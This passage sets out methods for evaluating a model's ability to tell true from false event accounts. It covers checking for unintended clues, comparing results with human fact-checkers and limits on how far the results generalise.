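If the answer is "yes", researchers should check again for shortcuts. When the true and false accounts differ only in which bridge fell, a model without search has little evidence to tell them apart. It might detect that the picture shows the wrong kind of bridge or that a detail is implausible, but its explanations should then mention such evidence. If they don't, the test probably contains unintended clues to the answer.

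Comparing the model with human fact-checkers helps explain a negative answer. If the fact-checkers succeed with the same search results, the evidence was available and the model failed to use it. If they also fail, the evidence may not have existed yet, and the team should repeat the search later.

The results apply only to the models, languages and generators tested. Testing a newer model requires new events, because the old ones may be in its training data.
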